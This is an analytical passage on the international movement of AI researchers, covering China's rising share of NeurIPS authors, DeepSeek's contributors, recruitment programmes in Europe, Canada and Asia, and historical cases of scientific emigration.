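The size of the effect in the 1920s is a poor guide to the present. The quotas lasted four decades and excluded nearly everyone from some countries, while the new fees would exclude only people whose employers would not pay them. The closest equivalents to the quotas are the travel restrictions, which block most students from countries such as Iran, a significant source of engineering graduate students.

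The quotas also show the limits of making exceptions for people who are already eminent. Isidor Rabi, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1944, came from Austria-Hungary as a baby. Selman Waksman, who won the prize in medicine for work that led to the first effective drug against tuberculosis, arrived from the Russian Empire at 22, before starting university. Both came before the quotas, and neither could have qualified for a visa that required extraordinary ability.

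## China's growing AI workforce

Most Chinese researchers who stay away from the United States now work in China, so China stands to gain more than any other country from American cuts and visa rules. But its AI workforce was growing fast long before the 2025 policies. That year it overtook the American workforce on a widely quoted measure, and about half of the rise in China's share came from growth in the number of researchers with Chinese degrees.

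### Where the authors at a leading conference work

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published that measure in September 2026 in the Carnegie Endowment's study of NeurIPS authors, the third in a series. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, produced the first two, on the 2019 and 2022 conferences. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of them. They took the career data from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to the conference and list their own degrees and jobs, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. AI tools processed the profiles, and people checked the results.

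The earlier samples were random but much smaller, such as the 2019 sample of 675 authors that Sheehan and Zhuang revisited. A sample of 10,000 has little random error, but it could still be biased, because it seems to include only people who had filled in a complete profile. In March 2026 The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers at the same conference and got similar results, which suggests that any bias is small.

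| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (10,280 authors) | 2025 (almost 4,000 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Retention rate: those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | about 33% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

The 2022 baseline is less certain than it appears in the table. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share that year at 42% rather than 46%, which would reduce the later fall from 12 points to 8. China's share is almost the same in both versions.

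The sample also probably favours China. Chinese academics often need papers at leading conferences to win promotion, as The Economist points out, while America's secretive frontier labs have less reason to publish. Google employed more of the NeurIPS authors than any other institution in 2022. By 2025 it had fallen behind Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, although it was still one of the world's strongest AI developers. The United States therefore probably employs more of the world's elite AI researchers than its 34% share suggests.

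Broader counts differ far more. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, whereas Stanford HAI counted about 220,500 in the United States alone. The two organizations clearly define "AI researcher" differently. Students make up 47% of Digital Science's total for China, compared with about 30% in the West.

### More graduates, and more of them staying

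A country's share of researchers can rise because it educates more of them or because more of those it educates stay. The Carnegie figures are detailed enough to separate the two. Multiplying the share of authors who earned their first degree in China by the share of that group working there gives the percentage of all authors who both studied and work in China.

| | First degree from China | Retention rate | Studied and work in China |
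|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| If only the number of graduates had grown | 57% | 57% | 32% |
| If only retention had risen | 46% | 69% | 32% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% |

The growing share of researchers with Chinese degrees and their greater tendency to stay would each have added about 6 points alone. Together they added 13, so each accounts for roughly half the rise. The Economist's sample shows a smaller rise in the number of graduates, and when the same calculation is done with its 2025 figures, retention accounts for about 60% of the increase.

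The products are slightly lower than China's full shares, which The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more precisely as 27.1% in 2022 and 40.6% in 2025. The difference, about one percentage point in each year, comes from people who earned their first degree abroad and work in China. They made up about 3% of the authors working there in 2025.

China had been retaining a growing share of its AI researchers for years. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* cites an earlier study which found that, in 2018, about three quarters of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked abroad, 85% of them in the United States. About a quarter therefore worked in China that year, and the share rose to a third in 2019, 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The early figures rest on small samples, but the share rose about twice as much between 2019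 and 2022 as it did over the next three years.

### Common misreadings

The most quoted number in the Carnegie study is a ratio of 30 to 1 between the United States and China. The study calls this a balance of "talent flows", so journalists understandably mistook it for a count of moves. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, "only one researcher made the reverse move". A New York Times article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), said much the same.

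For every 30 people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States, one person with an American first degree works in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. A returnee such as Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, belongs to neither group. If a thousand people returned to China as he did, the first group would shrink and the second would stay the same size, so the ratio would fall.

The study's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States is a stock too. It is the difference between the about 3,500 people in the sample who worked in the United States and the about 1,350 who had taken their first degree there. Some of those extra researchers arrived decades ago. China's "net loss" of 1,729 is likewise the number of people in the sample who had studied in China minus the number who worked there, not the number who left in 2025.

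The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States has fallen since 2022, although IANS reported that it had risen. The share of researchers in the United States who had studied in China did rise, by four percentage points. It was 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, so it was about 42% in 2025. Combined with the other Carnegie figures, these shares imply that about 38% of all the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States in 2022 and about 25% in 2025.

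Without that change, the United States would probably have kept its lead. If Chinese graduates had stayed at home and gone to the United States at the same rates in 2025 as in 2022, the United States would have employed about 42% of the authors and China about 34%. The gap would still have narrowed because of China's larger number of graduates.

Although the United States' share of authors fell, the number working there probably rose because the field was growing so quickly. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% in three years, while the number in China more than tripled. The number of Chinese graduates working in the United States would have risen by about three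 quarters. However, a conference that doubles in size also accepts people who would not have got in before.

The 2025 figures provide almost no evidence about the effects of the American measures of 2025 and 2026. Authors submitted their papers in May 2025, four months before the $100,000 charge on H-1B visas, and most of those working in American laboratories had decided to go there years earlier. The figures could reflect the China Initiative and the 2020 proclamation that bars some Chinese graduate students, but any effect of the more recent fees and funding cuts would appear only in figures from later conferences.

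### Who built DeepSeek

Few conference authors have built a leading model. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides more direct evidence about people who have, because its papers list large numbers of contributors. Its R1 model surprised American developers in January 2025 by coming close to their best reasoning models at a reported fraction of the cost.

In April 2025, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the 223 people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, adds two more papers, up to the V4 model, and covers 356 people. They could establish the careers of 271. Of these, 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2% in the first study. The share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on how many of the other 85 had worked or studied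 abroad.

The most experienced researchers were more likely to have been abroad. Thirty-one researchers appear on all seven papers, and Johnston and Zegart count only ten of them as having purely Chinese careers. The 80 contributors with an American affiliation at any point averaged 4,108 citations, while the median for all contributors was 681. A few heavily cited papers can raise an average a lot, so the real gap is probably smaller than the difference between those two numbers.

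The Economist, by contrast, reports that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree. The two findings could both be right, because a researcher can spend a year at an American university or company without taking a degree, and the two counts may use different definitions of the core team.

Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the contributors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and that those who had spent longer in the United States were no less likely to return. They treat this as evidence that America is failing to keep the people it trains, but it is poor evidence because they studied only contributors to a Chinese company's papers, most of whom would be expected to be in China. A similar study of OpenAI's staff would find that most Chinese researchers stay in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of 87 in 100 is better evidence, because they started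 with people working in the United States.

Still, the study shows that a team trained mostly in China can produce models close to the frontier. Before DeepSeek, it was reasonable to think Chinese companies needed a steady supply of people from Stanford or Google. The companies clearly benefit from hiring such people, but a visa rule that kept them from returning to China would not prevent the companies from building near-frontier models.

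### Returnees and a Nobel laureate

Some recent returnees are very senior. Wu Yonghui, who helped build Google's translation system and became a vice-president at Google DeepMind, left in early 2025 after about 17 years at Google. He now leads basic AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Princeton, where he devised ReAct, a widely used method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. He then worked on agents at OpenAI, and in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent named him its chief AI scientist.

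Another researcher whose name is spelled Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, partly because he objected to how the company had described China. He went to Google DeepMind, not to China. Some accounts confuse the two men.

Wu and Yao moved between companies, and neither depended on a federal grant. Both could have stayed in well-paid American jobs. The knowledge they took with them was probably more valuable than a professor's would have been, because frontier labs no longer publish much of what they learn about training models.

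Less famous researchers are also returning more often. In 2019, 12% of the NeurIPS authors who had left China for graduate school had come back, according to The Economist. By 2025, 28% had. Researchers who had recently returned told the newspaper that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. Some had moved back even though they still thought America was a better place for research.

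Researchers also continue to leave China. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong, then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and three colleagues wrote the 2015 paper on ResNet, a way to train much deeper neural networks. The journal *Nature* found that the paper was the most cited of this century. He is now a professor at MIT and works part-time for Google DeepMind.

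In July 2026 Tsinghua University in Beijing announced that the chemist Omar Yaghi was joining it full-time from Berkeley. The move attracted attention because he is not Chinese. Yaghi was born in Jordan, came to the United States at 15, and shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for porous materials that can trap gases or collect water from the air. At Tsinghua he will set up an institute that uses AI to design materials, aiming to develop them about ten times faster.

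Times Higher Education's *Visa rules making scientists ‘despair’, says China-bound Nobelist* (2026) quotes Yaghi as saying that "our budgets are strapped" and that the United States was becoming less generous with visas. He was describing the problems of young scientists and did not give these as his reasons for leaving. Tsinghua had made him an honorary professor in 2022, well before the cuts, and was now offering him an institute of his own.

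His move adds little to China's ability to build AI systems, because he applies AI to chemistry. But it may help Tsinghua recruit other foreigners. Until now, as Times Higher Education notes, the scientists moving from the West to China have mainly been Chinese people going home.

### The K visa

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), created the K visa to attract more young foreigners in science and technology. The visa took effect on 1 October, less than two weeks after President Trump announced the $100,000 charge on H-1B visas. China had created the visa before Trump's announcement, but the coincidence in timing led many newspapers to present it as China's response.

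The K visa allows more entries and longer stays than the 12 existing types of ordinary visa, according to the official notice *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025). Applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. The government did not say who counted as young or talented. The South China Morning Post reported that two existing schemes for young scientists had age limits of 40 and 45. It also reported that state television expected the visa to go to graduates and staff of "renowned" universities and research institutes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

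Many Chinese internet users objected to the announcement, asking why the government was inviting foreign graduates when so many Chinese graduates could not find work. Officials did not make clear whether the visa alone allowed its holder to take an ordinary job.

The Carnegie figures predate the K visa, so they can't show whether it works. Only about 3% of the NeurIPS authors working in China had earned their first degree in another country, compared with roughly two thirds of those working in the United States. Some of that 3% were probably Chinese citizens who had gone abroad to university. Language is a large obstacle to attracting foreign researchers, and so is the difficulty of settling permanently, which a visa allowing more entries does not solve.

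Relying on domestic researchers limits China's AI capability less than it would a small country's, because China can fill its laboratories with its own graduates. But China draws on one country's researchers, while the United States can choose from every country's when it admits them.

### Limits on travel

China has also made it harder for some of its AI workers to leave the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. Other journalists reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Since 15 September 2026 the government has imposed exit restrictions on people who break its export controls, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

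Nobody has published a count of the people affected, and the 2025 reports came from unnamed sources. The limits came too late to explain much of the rise in retention up to spring 2025.

In future, travel restrictions could raise retention by preventing researchers from leaving, which would make it a worse measure of China's appeal. They could also deter the researchers China most wants to attract. Someone with a job at Google and a child in a California school may hesitate to accept an offer from Beijing if an employer there could stop them from travelling. Researchers who can't attend conferences abroad also lose contacts and ideas, though less so in a field that publishes most of its papers online.

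### Chinese universities, Chinese jobs or American policy

American policy can explain at most about half of the rise in China's share of NeurIPS authors. The other half came from the growing number of authors with first degrees from Chinese universities, wherever they later worked.

Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and American universities about 500,000, according to a Washington Post article by Ma, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). China has more than four times as many people, so it awarded slightly fewer per person. Tsinghua alone educated 4% of The Economist's sample, compared with 1% for MIT. Nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors in the sample were Chinese.

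It is harder to say how much of this the Chinese government planned. The growth of Chinese science since the 1990s explains a jump in Chinese authors between 2017 and 2018 better than the national AI strategy of 2017 does. MIT Technology Review attributed the jump mainly to universities that had opened AI programmes after the strategy, but a student who started such a programme in 2017 would hardly have had a paper at NeurIPS a year later, so the new authors must have begun their studies well before the strategy.

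The causes of higher retention are more disputed. Ma and Yang attribute it to jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but don't estimate how much each contributed. Ma told reporters that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot was now "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley. Stan adds that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving staff shares to keep them, and that state recruitment schemes such as the Qiming Plan offer returning scientists salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing.

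Some students have lost places at American universities because of suspicion about links to China. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' links to China. Flynn and colleagues found a 15% drop in ethnically Chinese students' chance of entering American doctoral programmes. The share of Chinese graduates at NeurIPS who worked in the United States fell by more, about a third between 2022 and 2025, although the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and fields. Students who chose other English-speaking countries instead of the United States did not raise China's retention rate.

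India is a useful comparison because neither the China Initiative nor the 2020 proclamation applied to Indians. MacroPolo found that nearly all of India's elite AI researchers worked abroad in 2019, but that a fifth worked in India by 2022. The share of all elite researchers who worked outside their home country fell from 55% to 42% over the same three years. The pandemic must have contributed to this, since it closed borders and consulates everywhere, and so must the spread of AI jobs to more countries. Some of the increase in Chinese retention would therefore probably have happened even if the United States had treated Chinese researchers as before.

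Up to 2025, Chinese education and jobs seem to have done more than American policy to build China's AI workforce. American policy probably contributed a little by making jobs in China look safer to people who had a choice. Its effect could grow as students respond to the measures of 2025 and 2026, because students who would once have put up with a difficult visa process to join a better laboratory abroad can now find a good one in China.

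Ma has urged the United States to repeal the 2020 proclamation, arguing that the American AI industry depends heavily on Chinese researchers. The proclamation could provide a better test of the effect of American policy, because it appears to exclude graduates of Beihang University but not those of Peking University. The two universities are a few kilometres apart and send graduates to the same employers. If the share of AI graduates who stay in China has risen much faster at Beihang than at Peking University since 2020, the visa rule is the most likely reason.

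## Recruitment by Europe, Canada and other countries

China has built its AI workforce mainly from its own graduates, but most other countries that hope to gain from the American cuts are trying to recruit people who work in the United States. EU members alone had 101 national and regional programmes to attract or keep researchers by February 2026, up from 65 in May 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Over 100 national and regional initiatives aim to attract global research talent* (2026). These programmes have moved some scientists, but few of the publicly named recruits work on AI.

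### Choose Europe

The EU's own programme, Choose Europe for Science, is the largest. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 when she announced it in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The total reached €1.85 billion on 3 December 2026, after she added €700 million for the European Research Council (ERC) (The Brussels Times, *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU*, 2026).

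The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research in every subject. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. Under Choose Europe, anyone who moves from outside Europe can ask for up to €2 million more to set up a laboratory or team. Winners can also work in Britain, Switzerland and other countries that take part in the EU's research programme. A new grant for leading researchers will pay €7 million over seven years, according to Ad Valvas' *More and more US researchers want to go to Europe* (2026).

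A smaller part of Choose Europe tries to give postdoctoral researchers steadier jobs. Each participating institution must hire at least three of them for up to five years. The EU pays for the first two or three years and the institution for the rest, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU initiative "Choose Europe for Science" launched* (2025). In April 2026 the Commission chose 16 projects from 58 proposals, which implies at least 48 jobs. The scheme favours several fields, including AI, but its whole budget is €20 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EC presents first 16 projects selected under MSCA's 'Choose Europe for Science'* (2026).

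### Applications and moves

People often cite the rise in applications to the European Research Council (ERC) from researchers based in the United States as evidence of a brain drain. By some accounts, their applications for Starting Grants rose from 60 in the 2024 call to 169 in the 2026 call. The ERC's *ERC Starting Grants* (2026) confirms the 169 but compares it only with the previous year's 116. Their applications for the ERC's two grants for more experienced researchers rose faster, from a much lower starting point.

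| ERC grant | US-based applicants, previous call | US-based applicants, latest completed call | US-based winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting (early career) | 116 | 169 | 20 |
| Consolidator (mid-career) | 19 | 64 | – |
| Advanced (senior) | 23 | 114 | 9 |
| Total | 158 | 347 | |

Applicants have to agree to relocate only if their bid succeeds, according to Science|Business, so they can keep the option of moving open without committing to it. About 12% of US-based applicants for Starting Grants won one, as did about 8% of those for Advanced Grants.

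Researchers who win European Research Council (ERC) grants may not move to Europe completely. The ERC normally requires them to spend at least half their working time there, so some can keep an American post. Seven of the 13 people outside Europe who won Advanced Grants asked for the extra money to set up a laboratory, according to the ERC's *ERC Advanced Grants* (2026). Synergy Grants, which fund teams, allow one member to stay outside Europe. Times Higher Education's *US representation almost doubles among ERC team grant winners* (2025) reports that the number of US-based Synergy Grant winners rose from 12 to 21. This increase is therefore better evidence of collaboration than of migration.

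Some of the winners are also Europeans returning home. They still add to Europe's research, but some would have returned without Choose Europe. The ERC had already funded 450 American researchers by early 2025, about 25 a year, so having a few dozen winners with American connections is not new.

Applications from within Europe have grown even faster than those from outside. In the latest round of Starting Grants, which closed in October 2026, total applications rose by 60% to 7,710, while those from outside the participating countries rose by 41.5%, so the share from outside fell.

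### The national programmes

The national programmes differ in how much they pay and for how long. The British and Canadian entries in the last column are targets.

| Programme | Money | Terms | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose France for Science | About €30 million for the first group | State pays up to half of each project | 46 selected, 41 of them working in the United States |
| Tulip Fund, Netherlands | €50 million | Open to threatened academics from any country | 34 selected, 29 from or working in the United States |
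| Global Talent Fund, Britain | £54 million | Relocation and research costs over five years, at 12 institutions | 60 to 80, including team members |
| Global Impact+ initiative, Canada | C$1.7 billion over up to 13 years | Professors' chairs worth C$500,000 or C$1 million a year for eight years, plus equipment and junior posts | More than 1,000 |

The French figures come from a company blog post, *Europe Is Spending €900 Million to Recruit American Scientists* (Klein, 2026), so they are less reliable than the others. The Dutch figures come from *America's scientists are looking abroad. Can European business cash in?* (Birchall, 2026). France also has Choose CNRS, a recruitment programme at its national research centre. *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the programme recruited Kenneth Long, an American particle physicist who moved in February 2026 and now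 divides his time between Lyon and Geneva.

Aix-Marseille University reportedly received 298 applications for its Safe Place for Science programme, and it had hosted about 60 researchers by February 2026. In the second half of 2025, Germany's Global Minds Initiative selected 166 people and an Austrian programme awarded 25 fellowships.

The Commission says about 30 of the programmes run by EU countries have selected more than 1,500 researchers in total. But programmes that governments started or expanded in 2025 selected only 340 of them. Most of the rest would presumably have been selected even without the American cuts, and some of the 1,500 may not have arrived yet.

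Britain's best-known recruits are brain scientists. Ron Mangun won money from the Global Talent Fund and is moving from the University of California, Davis, to Birmingham with his wife, Tamara Swaab, who also has a post there. Megan Peters left a permanent post at the University of California, Irvine, for University College London and took a pay cut, according to Michigan Public's *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K*. Britain has also set aside about £25 million for Turing AI Global Fellowships, one of the few programmes reserved for AI researchers from abroad.

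Canada announced the details of its fund in December 2025. *America's Brain Drain*, a database of named scientists compiled by Scientists Leaving USA, includes six holders of Canada's new Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs, which appear to be the fund's chairs under another name. They work on subjects such as forestry, fisheries, geology and medical sensors, and none is mainly an AI researcher. Funding these fields is reasonable, since American cuts have hit environmental science hard, but it does little for Canada's AI capability.

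### How many work on AI

Nobody has published a count of AI researchers who moved through these programmes. The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 Statistics* (2026) sorts the 421 winners into 28 subject panels, including one for computer science, but does not list the panels of the 20 winners who applied from the United States. If those 20 were spread evenly across the panels, fewer than one would be a computer scientist. The true number could easily be two or three, and some researchers apply AI in other subjects.

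The programmes were designed for university scientists who had lost grants or feared losing them. Researchers at OpenAI or Google have not lost grants, and they probably already earn far more than European professors.

American companies can also bring AI researchers to Europe without a public programme. In late 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind in Zurich to start an office there, and in 2025 Meta hired all three from OpenAI. Switzerland gained from having these researchers, though the companies competing for them were all American.

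Doctoral students may be a better prospect, and they cost much less to recruit than professors. Alex Worsham, an American cybersecurity specialist, told Birchall that funding cuts and government interference had led him to take his doctorate in Oslo instead of the United States. However, this is only one case, and students who train in Europe can still leave for an American company.

### The sums involved

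Choose Europe's €1.85 billion, spread over several years, is about $2.1 billion at 2026 exchange rates. NSF's spending on awards fell by about $1.8 billion in one year, so even if all of Choose Europe's money went to Americans, it would replace little more than that one-year fall.

The number of places is also small compared with the number of grants lost in the United States. Europe's new or expanded national programmes have chosen 340 researchers. Birchall cites a count of 8,007 grants that the Trump administration froze or ended at three American research agencies, of which 5,187 have been restored. That leaves about 2,800 lost grants, many of which supported more than one person.

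The grants compare even less well with pay at the frontier labs. A Starting Grant comes to about $340,000 a year and has to cover a whole team, while the average OpenAI employee received about $1.5 million in shares in 2025. That same year, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years, more than four times the size of the Tulip Fund.

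Few researchers receive offers like Deitke's, and some accept lower pay to have academic freedom or live in Europe. Public programmes can realistically compete for these researchers and for specialists whose skills American companies do not want.

### Posts, computers and capital

Europe's first difficulty is a shortage of research posts. The ERC awarded 421 Starting Grants in 2026, down from 478 the year before, and the success rate fell from 12.2% to 8.8%, according to Times Higher Education's *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls* (2026). If it awarded 421 again in the next round, about 5.5% of applicants would succeed. Von der Leyen's extra €700 million should help, but unless the number of grants grows, each grant to a newcomer will leave one fewer for researchers already in Europe. American mathematicians faced the same problem when Soviet émigrés arrived in the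 1990s.

Grants also don't provide permanent jobs. Those have to come from universities, many of which are short of money. Canadian universities lost income after the government began limiting foreign student numbers in 2024. AAU's *Resources on American Researchers Leaving the United States* (2026), a list of press coverage, includes reports of impending cuts at Canadian universities and of British visa costs high enough to deter Americans.

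AI researchers also need compute. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which scientists in many fields share. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 chips in one data centre for its own models. The EU plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If it builds them, researchers in Europe could attempt much larger experiments, but the leading companies will probably have moved further ahead by then.

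New companies then need enough capital to grow. Mistral, the French maker of Europe's best-known language models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a record for a European AI company at the time. Its largest new investor was ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines. American developers have raised many times as much. Differing rules across EU countries also make it harder for start-ups to expand, and the Commission has proposed a single legal company form, EU-INC. Von der Leyen did not mention the proposal when she announced the new research money, according to Tech.eu's *Choose Europe* (2026).

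### Yann LeCun's company

Yann LeCun, the most prominent AI researcher to start a company in Europe since 2025, did so without a recruitment programme. LeCun, who was born in France, helped to develop deep learning and founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and set up Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. He remains a professor at New York University.

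LeCun left mainly because he disagreed with the direction of American AI companies. He thinks systems trained to predict text will never understand the physical world well enough to plan reliably. AMI is working on "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data. Such a model reduces a scene to a compact description of what matters, then predicts how that description will change. It does not predict every pixel of the next image, because much of the image is unpredictable. A robot could use the model to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

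In March 2026 AMI raised $1.03 billion, about half as much as the EU has promised for all of Choose Europe. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment. Five European and American funds led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Nvidia, Samsung, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the French public investment bank Bpifrance also invested.

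Many of AMI's senior staff came from Meta, including Michael Rabbat, who leads the work on world models, and Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, who ran Meta's business in Europe. The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, is a French entrepreneur who sold an earlier company to Facebook. Saining Xie, the chief scientist, came from New York University and Google DeepMind. AMI also has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore, so not everyone it hires moves to France.

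AMI had no product or revenue when it raised the money. LeBrun said it would begin with basic research and that commercial uses could take years. The best early evidence for its approach is V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025 after training it on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could guide robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and move objects, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts. This result is promising, but Google had already adapted language models to control robots in 2023.

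France gained AMI, a well-funded company, partly because it already had people LeCun could hire. Meta, an American company, opened a laboratory in Paris in 2015, and two of Mistral's three founders had worked there. That laboratory did more to prepare Paris for AMI than any recent recruitment programme.

### Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have tied recruitment more closely to universities and computing power. Most of their recruitment efforts began before the American cuts, so the results are weak evidence of what the cuts changed.

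Singapore's two largest universities have recruited abroad for decades. Changhuei Yang, an imaging specialist, recently left Caltech for the National University of Singapore. In 2024 the government promised up to S$500 million for AI computing, and in January 2026 it pledged more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. Its national AI programme makes SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, but builds them on foreign open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Google DeepMind has opened a research laboratory in Singapore, which means that the country, like Britain, hosts advanced work owned by a foreign company.

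South Korea depends much more on its own graduates. The government now aims to attract 2,000 researchers from abroad by 2030, but the country has recently lost more AI workers than it has gained. South Korea has been quicker to obtain compute. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and four large companies.

The South Korean government also lends chips to companies that compete to build a national AI model. By January 2026 LG had trained its own model with 236 billion parameters, and SK Telecom had trained one with 519 billion. Officials dropped Naver, the country's main search company, from the contest because its entry reused part of a Chinese model. The contest has added to South Korea's AI capability, mainly through the work of domestic engineers and the companies that employ them.

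The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a country that built AI capability through recruitment when it had very little before. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which gives its graduate students full scholarships. The university hired Eric Xing from Carnegie Mellon University as president and recruited most of its professors from abroad. A separate state institute released the Falcon models, one of which briefly led a widely used ranking of open-weight models in 2023.

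The university, which has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, has since built its own models. In September 2025 it released K2 Think, which was based on Qwen, but three months later it released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it trained from scratch. None of these models matches the best American or Chinese ones, but a country of about 11 million people could hardly have produced them so soon without foreign researchers.

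Abu Dhabi could offer those researchers large computers as well as good salaries because the state controls the university and much of the local AI industry. But it needs American permission to import the most advanced chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, on condition that it met American security and reporting rules.

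## What the cases share, and how much researchers matter beside computing power

In each of the cases below, a country lost researchers or kept them out. In most of them, as in Abu Dhabi, money and equipment mattered as well as people. China and Europe appear as destinations.

| Case | What pushed people out or kept them away | How much of the field it affected | What awaited them elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
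| Germany, 1933 | Dismissal for ancestry or politics | About 15% of university researchers | Few jobs at first, some subsidised by charities |
| Qian Xuesen, 1955 | Loss of clearance, then deportation | One leading scientist | A state missile programme |
| Britain, 1973 | Loss of research money | Unknown, but worst at Edinburgh | Posts overseas, some in American laboratories |
| Soviet Union, after 1991 | Collapse of pay, open borders | About 9% of mathematicians emigrated | A nearly fixed number of university posts |
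| China Initiative, from 2018 | Investigations and the fear of them | Ten of 100 elite Chinese AI researchers had moved to China by 2025 | Good university posts and eager investors |
| Russia, from 2022 | War, repression, conscription | About 0.8% of scholars a year, at least 11% of very active programmers | Supporting roles in research, jobs in Western companies |
| American funding cuts, from 2025 | Cancelled grants and fewer new ones | New NSF awards 46% below average in fiscal 2026 | Small European programmes, company jobs |
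| American visa rules, from 2025 | Fees, refusals, uncertainty | New foreign enrolment down 17% | Better universities and jobs at home, especially in China |

The consequences are harder to establish, above all for the recent cases.

| Case | Effect on the losing country | Effect on the receiving country | Delay | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Weaker students and departments for decades | About 31% more American patents in the émigrés' fields of chemistry | Gain peaked after 20 to 30 years | Strong, though the size of the gain is uncertain |
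| Qian Xuesen, 1955 | Little | Probably some years saved on missiles | Five years to the first missile | Weak on Qian's own share |
| Britain, 1973 | A slow decade in AI | Nobody has measured it | Ten years until the recovery | Weak, mostly participants' accounts |
| Soviet Union, after 1991 | Many scientists gave up research | Displaced young Americans, little change in total output | A few years | Strong for mathematics |
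| China Initiative, from 2018 | About 10% fewer citations for biomedical researchers with Chinese co-authors | A few AI leaders, but fewer top papers | About a year | Good on research, weak on AI |
| Russia, from 2022 | No frontier lab, after losing chips and capital as well | Skilled staff and one large company, Nebius | Months | Weak on causes |
| American funding cuts, from 2025 | Fewer grants, unknown effect on AI | A few hundred scientists, few of them in AI | Mostly the 2030s | Good on money, poor on departures |
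| American visa rules, from 2025 | Fewer new students, unknown effect on AI | Nobody has measured it | Five to ten years | Early, and hard to separate from other causes |

### When departures mattered

Established researchers mostly kept working, wherever they ended up. Younger people lost teachers, first jobs or the chance to enter the country, which is why many of the delays are so long.

American chemistry gained from the German émigrés, while American mathematics hardly gained from the Soviet ones, probably because chemical companies could create new jobs and mathematics departments could not. The length of the studies may also explain some of the difference. The gain in chemistry took at least 20 years to peak, but the count of mathematicians' papers ends in 2008, only 17 years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

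Growing AI companies can create jobs too, but an AI researcher needs a share of the company's chips as well as a salary. If a lab can't get more chips, a new recruit may just slow down other researchers' experiments, which is the same problem the mathematics departments had.

Researchers also made more of a difference while a field was small and cheap, as neural network research was when Canada supported it. By contrast, Germany's bomb project and Yandex's language models needed industrial resources that they would not have gained by keeping every scientist.

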